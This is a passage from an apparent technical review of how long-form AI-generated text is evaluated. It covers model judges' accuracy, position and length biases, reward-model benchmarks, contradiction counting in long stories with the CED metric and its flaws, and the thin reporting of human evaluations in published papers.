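The 32 combinations of judge and setup averaged 56.4%, while guessing between two texts would score 50%. A score below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because some tasks allow ties and a judge was marked wrong if it refused or ran out of context.

Qwen3-Max with references did best, at 67.4%, but that average leaves out creative writing, which had no references. About three-quarters of the average gain from references came from the last row, where the judge mainly compares a final answer with the correct one.

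For creative writing, a rubric made no difference, and no judge scored above 64%. These texts were fairly short, so length probably wasn't the main difficulty. As texts got longer, four strong judges tended to do worse on surveys, long analyses and reports in their original layout, but not on creative writing or medical reviews.

Model judges can also overrate an answer because it contains a lot of material. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

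The order of the texts also affects a model judge's verdict. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two texts in each creative writing pair, GPT-4o mini changed its preference in 78.7% of cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 62.0% and Kimi K2.6 in 10.6%. A judge that changes its preference is right in one order and wrong in the other, so these pairs contribute an accuracy of 50%. On the remaining pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right about 72% of the time and Kimi K2.6 only about 57%. A consistent judge can therefore still be inaccurate, but asking twice and discarding the pairs where the verdict changes may help with some judges.

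Another option is to replace one overall grade with many short questions. *Lost-in-the-Middle in Long-Text Generation* (2025) uses 12 questions for each long summary of research papers. One model answers them from the summary alone, and another compares those answers with reference answers. In a preliminary check, people's preferences matched the second model's on 70.8% of answer pairs. This method tests whether a summary contains the right information, but not whether it is well written. It also needs source documents, which an invented story doesn't have.

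### Reward models for long answers

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models and judges on question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. In the first four areas, a model must pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. In mathematical reasoning, it compares a correct answer with an incorrect one.

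The highest overall score, 74.9%, came from a reward model with only 3 billion parameters, a classifier that outputs a score directly instead of writing a verdict. On the writing tasks, the best classifier reached 83.1%.

General-purpose models did much worse when they had to grade each answer separately. The table shows their accuracy on the writing tasks.

| Judge | Grading each answer | Choosing the best of four |
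|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.9% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% | 72.2% |

The main reason is that these models often give several answers the same grade, and a tie for first place counts as an error. Ties also hurt training, because a group of answers with identical rewards gives GRPO no training signal.

These percentages don't measure agreement with people. Outside the reasoning tasks, GPT-4o wrote the grading criteria and scored the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed which was best. Chen and colleagues criticise the benchmark for this, and for answers that average only about 3,000 tokens. GPT-4o chose the "best" piece of writing only 56.9% of the time, although its grades had helped to determine which one that was, so the same model can evidently reach different verdicts depending on how researchers ask.

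Huang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. They had Gemini 2.5 write answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then inserted one false or harmful statement per 1,000 tokens. A second version of each answer had correct or harmless statements in the same places, and the judge had to choose the second version.

GPT-4o generally did worse as answers got longer, even though longer answers contained more errors. It was also worse at detecting errors in the middle than at either end. A Skywork classifier handled long answers better but was most accurate when the errors came near the end. If developers used this classifier as a reward, training might penalise a false claim in the conclusion more reliably than the same claim halfway through.

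Classifiers may not need long training examples. In another experiment, their accuracy barely changed with the length of the answers they were trained on, while judges that write their verdicts tended to do better after training on longer answers.

### Contradictions in stories

Instead of asking for an overall grade, *Lost in Stories* counts contradictions. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts provide only a basic situation, while others supply an opening, an outline, or both a beginning and an ending. The benchmark divides contradictions into five categories with 19 subtypes:

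| Category | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | 6 | A two-day journey later took a week |
| Characterization | 4 | A woman doesn't recognise her old friend |
| World-building and setting | 3 | A wizard breaks a stated rule of magic |
| Factual details | 3 | A character's eyes change colour |
| Narrative and style | 3 | The narrator switches from "I" to "she" |

A checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini goes through the story once for each category, extracts suspicious passages and compares them in pairs. It records both quotations and an explanation for each contradiction, so a person can verify the result. The score, called CED, is the number of contradictions per 10,000 words, averaged over a model's stories.

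| Model | CED | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 |
| Suri-I-ORPO | 2.445 | 4,279 |

The most common errors were in factual details and the timeline. Most models also made more errors when the prompt gave them little to start from.

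A low CED doesn't mean a story is good. Repeating a paragraph lowers the score because it adds words without adding a contradiction. This may have helped LongWriter-Zero, which often repeated itself in long stories in other tests. The benchmark's second measure ranks stories by words / (1 + contradictions), which rewards length even more directly. LongWriter-Zero came third of 21 systems on that measure, although its stories were on average much longer than requested.

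The researchers also examined where contradictions occur. For six of seven subtypes, the original fact appeared on average 20% to 24% of the way through a story and the contradiction 34% to 49% of the way through. If contradictory pairs were spread evenly, the averages would be 33% and 67%. Models may make fewer errors late in a story, but the checker may also miss more of them there.

In stories by two Qwen models, passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the stories as a whole, meaning the models were less certain which token to write next. The researchers suggest using high entropy as a warning to check a passage. They didn't test how many errors this would catch or how many false alarms it would cause.

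In a test on 200 model-written stories with 1,000 deliberate contradictions, the checker found 55% of the contradictions, and 88% of its reports matched a deliberate one. Two professional web novelists found far fewer, averaging either 13.9% or 17.1% (the paper gives both figures).

This is weak evidence that models are better at this than people. The novelists earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. If they worked eight hours a day, they spent less than five minutes on each story, while Suri's annotators needed 20 to 25 minutes to check a text of about 4,000 words.

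### Why error density falls in novels

Dividing by length makes sense for stories of up to about 10,000 words, where the number of reported errors grows roughly in proportion to length. For longer stories, it makes the results look too good. Wan and Chen first used a model judge on complete stories, which an early version of their agent had written with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Target length (words) | Contradictions reported per story | CED |
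|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 |

The judge doesn't list every contradiction in a very long text, so its count grows more slowly than the word count. This is probably why the CED fell by half, rather than because the longer stories were more consistent.

Wan and Chen correct this by having the judge look for errors in a similar amount of text each time. They insert a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words, which is the last 4 chapters of a 100,000-word story or the last 5 of a 50,000-word one. The judge still receives the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. In a 40-chapter story, for example, an error counts if a character's birth year in chapter 3 conflicts with the one in chapter 38, but not if the conflicting year is in chapter 20. The CED then counts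 only the words in the chapters after the marker.

Abandoned plot threads are an exception, because the judge searches the whole story for them. At 100,000 words, it can count threads from 40 chapters, while the CED divides by the length of only four. In stories by GPT-5.6 Luna, abandoned threads rose from 15% of reported errors at 10,000 words to 26% at 100,000. Leaving them out didn't change the overall comparison between methods.

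The judge still has to keep track of up to 90,000 earlier words. To test this, the researchers inserted 120 obvious contradictions, some with about 100,000 words between the conflicting statements. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge in their main experiments, found all of them and categorized 119 correctly. A weaker judge had found 93% of contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000, so this method needs a strong judge. Subtle contradictions may be harder to find even for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

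False alarms are a bigger concern. The researchers also inserted 24 pairs of statements that agreed, and the judge reported 25% of them as the kind of contradiction being tested. It assigned each real contradiction to about four subtypes on average, so the CED is better for comparing methods than for estimating how many mistakes a reader would find.

Even those comparisons require the same judge and instructions. On one set of 20 stories, marking every chapter for checking nearly tripled the number of reported errors, though the instructions were otherwise the same. On prompts from ConStory-Bench, stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one call had a CED about 70 times that of GPT-5's stories in the original study. The newer model is very unlikely to be 70 times less consistent, so most of that gap must come from the judging.

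### Judges from the writer's own family

Wan and Chen warn that DeepSeek-V4-Pro may favour stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, citing earlier evidence that models recognise and prefer their own writing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still gave higher grades to GPT-5.6 Luna's one-call stories, but this doesn't rule out bias, because Luna might have deserved a larger lead.

A better test would be to have judges from both families grade the same stories, then see whether the gap between the two writers changes with the judge. None of these studies of long texts does this. The risk is greater when related models provide both the reward and the final grade, as with LongWriter-Zero.

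### How reliable are human ratings?

Human ratings are the usual check on model judges, but published studies often say too little about how researchers collected the ratings. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate free-form generated text, including dialogue, summaries and stories.

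They looked for 20 details that help readers interpret or repeat an evaluation, and gave credit for any mention, however brief. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16, but the median was 7.

| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people rated | 98% |
| Number of texts or other items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
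| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

When a paper omits these details, readers cannot tell whether its evaluation is sound. The median number of raters was three, and the median sample had 170 items.

The missing sample-size calculations matter because small samples can detect only large differences. Suppose raters compare pairs of texts and truly prefer one method 55% of the time. By the standard formula, a study needs about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% significance level. A 60% preference needs about 195 comparisons, and a 70% preference about 47. One person would need 520 to 650 hours to make 780 comparisons at the pace of Suri's annotators.

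Human evaluation is becoming less common, which may be partly because of its cost. In a larger set of papers classified by language models, Mei and colleagues found that the share of ACL papers on free-form generation with any human evaluation fell from 66% in 2023 to 44% in 2025. About half of the papers they read themselves also used model judges, and a fifth of those used the judges for qualities that no person had rated.

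Researchers can save time by giving raters a summary of a long text, but the ratings then depend partly on the model that wrote the summary. In Self-Lengthen's evaluation, Quan and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the raters' summaries and to grade the fine-tuned models' answers. If GPT-4o missed a contradiction in a text, its summary would omit it, and the raters could easily miss it too. Agreement between the human ratings and GPT-4o's grades is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

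GPT-4o had written the training texts for the competing plan-and-write method, though, so a preference for its own writing can't explain Self-Lengthen's lead. Having some raters grade the same texts without the summaries would have shown how much the summaries influenced the scores.
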